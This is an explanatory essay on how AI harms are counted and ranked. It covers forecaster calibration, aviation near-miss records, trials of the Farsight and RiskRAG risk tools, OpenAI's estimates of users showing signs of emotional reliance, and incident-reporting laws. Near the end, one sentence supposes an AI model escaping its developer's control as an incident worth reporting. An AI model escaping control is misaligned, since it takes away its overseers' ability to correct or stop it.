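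Feedback can improve calibration by raising accuracy or by lowering confidence. In a 1962 experiment, students judged from personality tests whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. One group learned simple diagnostic rules and found out which of their answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%. Another group learned how overconfident they were. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, but their accuracy stayed at 68%. An AI expert who becomes less confident but no more accurate may still rank the risks wrongly.

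AI experts rarely make enough forecasts of harm to find out whether their probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days and is well calibrated, it should rain on 5 to 16 of those days about 95% of the time. Rain on 25 days would clearly show an error. An expert who gives a 10% chance to each of only ten AI failures would expect three or fewer to happen. But if the true chance were 20%, three or fewer would still happen 88% of the time, so the expert would probably never notice the mistake.

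An AI incident has much vaguer boundaries than rain, and even rain needs a clear definition before anyone can check forecasts of it. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,100 forecasts in a year, but nobody was sure whether they meant to count traces of less than a hundredth of an inch as rain. Their six-hour forecasts looked too high if traces didn't count, and their twelve-hour forecasts looked too low if traces did.

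### Near misses in aviation

Airlines have few crashes to learn from, so they also collect reports of near misses. According to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work for airlines and review these reports instead of examining wreckage. AI companies could keep similar records of failures that hurt nobody.

McGregor, like many others, attributes aviation's safety record to learning from every failure. This is plausible, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from the fall in accidents how much incident reports contributed.

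Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked at the link more directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. They found that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016).

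According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to events that had caused accidents before, such as fires on board and ice on the wings. They paid less attention to events that hadn't yet caused one, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. Madsen advised them to look harder at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that had become common.

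This is evidence that near-miss reports can change priorities, but also that people interpret them in light of past disasters. An AI company with a full record of near misses might likewise act on those that resemble a famous scandal and ignore the rest.

Sometimes nobody acts on the reports. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, then examined data from October 2021 to December 2024. The radio station WFDD reports that the board counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes, or about one for every 62 commercial flights in or out of the airport. In 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

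According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), "could have used any time". The NTSB concludes in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. It lists the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data as part of the accident's probable cause.

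Warnings are easier to see after a crash. Other airports may have had just as many close encounters without a collision, and investigators had no reason to look at them. If the FAA had compared the rate of close encounters per flight across airports, it could have learned before the crash whether Washington was unusual.

### Showing developers past incidents

Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that shows people relevant AI incidents while they design an application, inside the software where they write prompts. It finds news stories in the AI Incident Database that resemble the user's prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what could go wrong.

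Such people may otherwise give little thought to harm. Wang and colleagues first consulted ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. None of the six who lacked expertise in responsible AI usually considered possible harms while writing prompts.

The main trial had 42 participants from Google, half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an AI email summariser might cause. They then used one of three tools to assess a filter for toxic text. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each tool, though they took into account how long each person was available. Finally, without help, participants listed the harms that an article summariser might cause.

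| Tool | What it offered | Average change in number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Incidents, AI suggestions and an interactive diagram for exploring harms | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Incidents and AI suggestions | +3.00 |
| Written guide | Existing advice and a list of types of harm | −0.14 |

Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which tool each person had used. The average scores didn't change significantly for any tool, which might mean the extra harms were as realistic as the original ones. But the raters agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a change in quality.

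Farsight did change what people thought about. Most participants had first thought of technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. After using either version of Farsight, more of them began with who would use the product and how, and more considered misuse by scammers or hackers. This is promising because developers' model cards neglect misuse.

The incidents may have contributed little to that result, though. Participants rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features, and some said that the stories weren't relevant or took too long to read. One story concerned bias in software that detects emotion in text. Some participants saw at once that their toxicity filter could have the same problem, but others overlooked it. The trial didn't test Farsight without the incidents, so it can't show what they added.

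*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts a full risk report for an AI model. The tool searches 2,672 model cards and 649 incidents for similar models and tasks. A language model then turns the results into a list of risks, matches the risks to likely uses and suggests remedies.

RiskRAG also ranks the risks, placing a risk higher if it affects more of the example uses or has caused harm in a recorded incident. In one report, leaking personal data ranked above repeating biases in the training data because only the leak came from the incident records. This rule doesn't account for how often a harm happens per use. It also gives a lower rank to slow harms that journalists miss, so the tool could pass on the faults of news-based data to every developer who uses it.

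Rao and colleagues checked RiskRAG's output against the model cards of popular models. With the settings they chose, the tool found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. For the ten most downloaded models, the researchers judged that most of the unlisted risks it suggested were relevant. But model cards are a poor guide to real harm, so matching them doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

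The researchers then asked 50 developers to write to a manager for permission to use an AI model in hiring. Each developer did this once with the risk section of an ordinary model card and once with a RiskRAG report on a different model. About 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG, and on average the group rated it better at setting priorities. These ratings show that developers liked RiskRAG's priorities, but they don't show whether those priorities were right.

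In the final trial, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for captioning photographs or subtitling broadcasts. They first chose from short descriptions, then read about risks and could change their choice. Each participant did one task with ordinary model cards and another with RiskRAG reports.

Three of the paper's authors scored people's explanations of their choices. With RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks and gave better arguments. Media professionals' scores also rose, but the difference could have been due to chance. Developers and media professionals lost confidence after reading about the risks, but RiskRAG didn't lower it significantly more than the ordinary cards did.

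The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone chose better. Because participants read about a real incident in both tasks, the trial tested a new kind of report rather than the effect of seeing incidents.

Both tools led people to list more risks, and RiskRAG improved some people's arguments. Neither trial tested whether people became better at judging which harms are common or serious. The case for training experts is currently stronger, because forecasting tournaments have at least compared trained people's predictions with real outcomes.

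### Counting users as well as cases

A steady supply of news stories could make a ranking worse. A developer who reads about three deepfake scams every week may come to overrate their risk because the stories are easy to remember. This is the main objection to tools like Farsight, but it isn't decisive, because Pachur found that news coverage predicted people's estimates of causes of death in only one of three datasets. A vivid story could also correct the view of a developer who had never thought about fraud. But without knowing how often the harm happens, no one can tell whether the story improved the developer's estimate or made it worse.

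Companies can provide the missing figure by measuring how people use their products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three problems. That month, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, which is the basis for the approximate numbers of people in the table.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
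| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, but no database built from news stories could come close to recording 1.2 million people in a week. The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had only just passed 1,800 by mid-November 2026.

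The estimate for emotional attachment is uncertain. OpenAI called its figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the detection system found 90% of attached users but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other people. It would then flag 0.15% of all users when only 0.056%, or about 445,000 people, were attached. If it instead missed half of attached users and never flagged anyone wrongly, the same 0.15% would mean that 2.4 million people were attached.

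A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. The same 1.2 million people might show signs every week, or many might show them for a week and then stop. The figure doesn't measure how many came to harm either, which would be 12,000 people at a rate of 1% but 120 at 0.01%.

Despite these large gaps, the estimate is better than a count of incidents. It shows that emotional reliance isn't confined to a few people in the news, and that researchers next need to find out how often attachment leads to harm.

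Data from ordinary use can also show whether a fix works outside a test. OpenAI estimated that its October update reduced the rate of unsatisfactory answers about emotional reliance by roughly 80% in real conversations. That drop is smaller than the company's difficult automated tests had implied but larger than clinicians found when they compared the new model with GPT-4o.

### Sampling ordinary conversations

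Researchers could avoid the bias towards newsworthy cases by checking a random sample of conversations. If they read 10,000 and found 15 with signs of emotional reliance, they would estimate a rate of 0.15%, with a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.25%. They would need about 256,000 conversations to estimate a rate that low to within a tenth of its value.

That is too many for people to read, but software could flag likely cases for them to review. Suppose it flags 3,000 conversations out of a million. Reviewers read a random 300 of those and confirm half, which implies about 1,500 real cases. The flagged conversations can't show how many cases the software missed, so the reviewers also read 10,000 that it didn't flag. They find one more case, which implies that the software missed about 100. Because they found only one, the number missed could be anywhere from about three to 550.

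Privacy limits how much researchers can learn from chatbot conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets, and somebody has to read some of these conversations to check the software. Removing names helps, but other details can still identify a person. Researchers could study only people who give permission, but those people may use chatbots differently from people who refuse.

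The company also decides what counts as emotional reliance, which conversations to examine and whether to publish the result. OpenAI has said its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. If the company allowed it, an independent auditor could solve part of this problem by choosing the sample and keeping the definitions fixed from year to year.

Random samples work best for common problems that are visible in a conversation. If a failure happens once in 100 million conversations, a sample of a million has a 1% chance of including it. A sample might include a scammer asking for a script, but it wouldn't show whether anyone lost money. Bank records and surveys of victims would show that better.

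### What companies must report

Legal liability gives companies a strong reason to keep their records private. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders compare risks across the industry.

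The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones. As enacted in 2025, the California law also requires the state's emergency services office to combine and anonymise the reports in a yearly summary, starting in 2027. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that governments still had no system for collecting, analysing and sharing incident data at scale. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

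Reports of the most serious incidents could reveal failures that companies would otherwise hide, such as a model escaping its developer's control. They won't show how common fraud or emotional reliance is, because most individual cases fall far below the threshold for reporting.

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because they already have ways to collect security data and would face less political resistance. That may be the quickest way to get any official data. But if governments stop there, their records will contain many attacks and few cases of unfair decisions or dependence on chatbots. Experts who rank risks by counting those records would give attackers even more weight than they do now.
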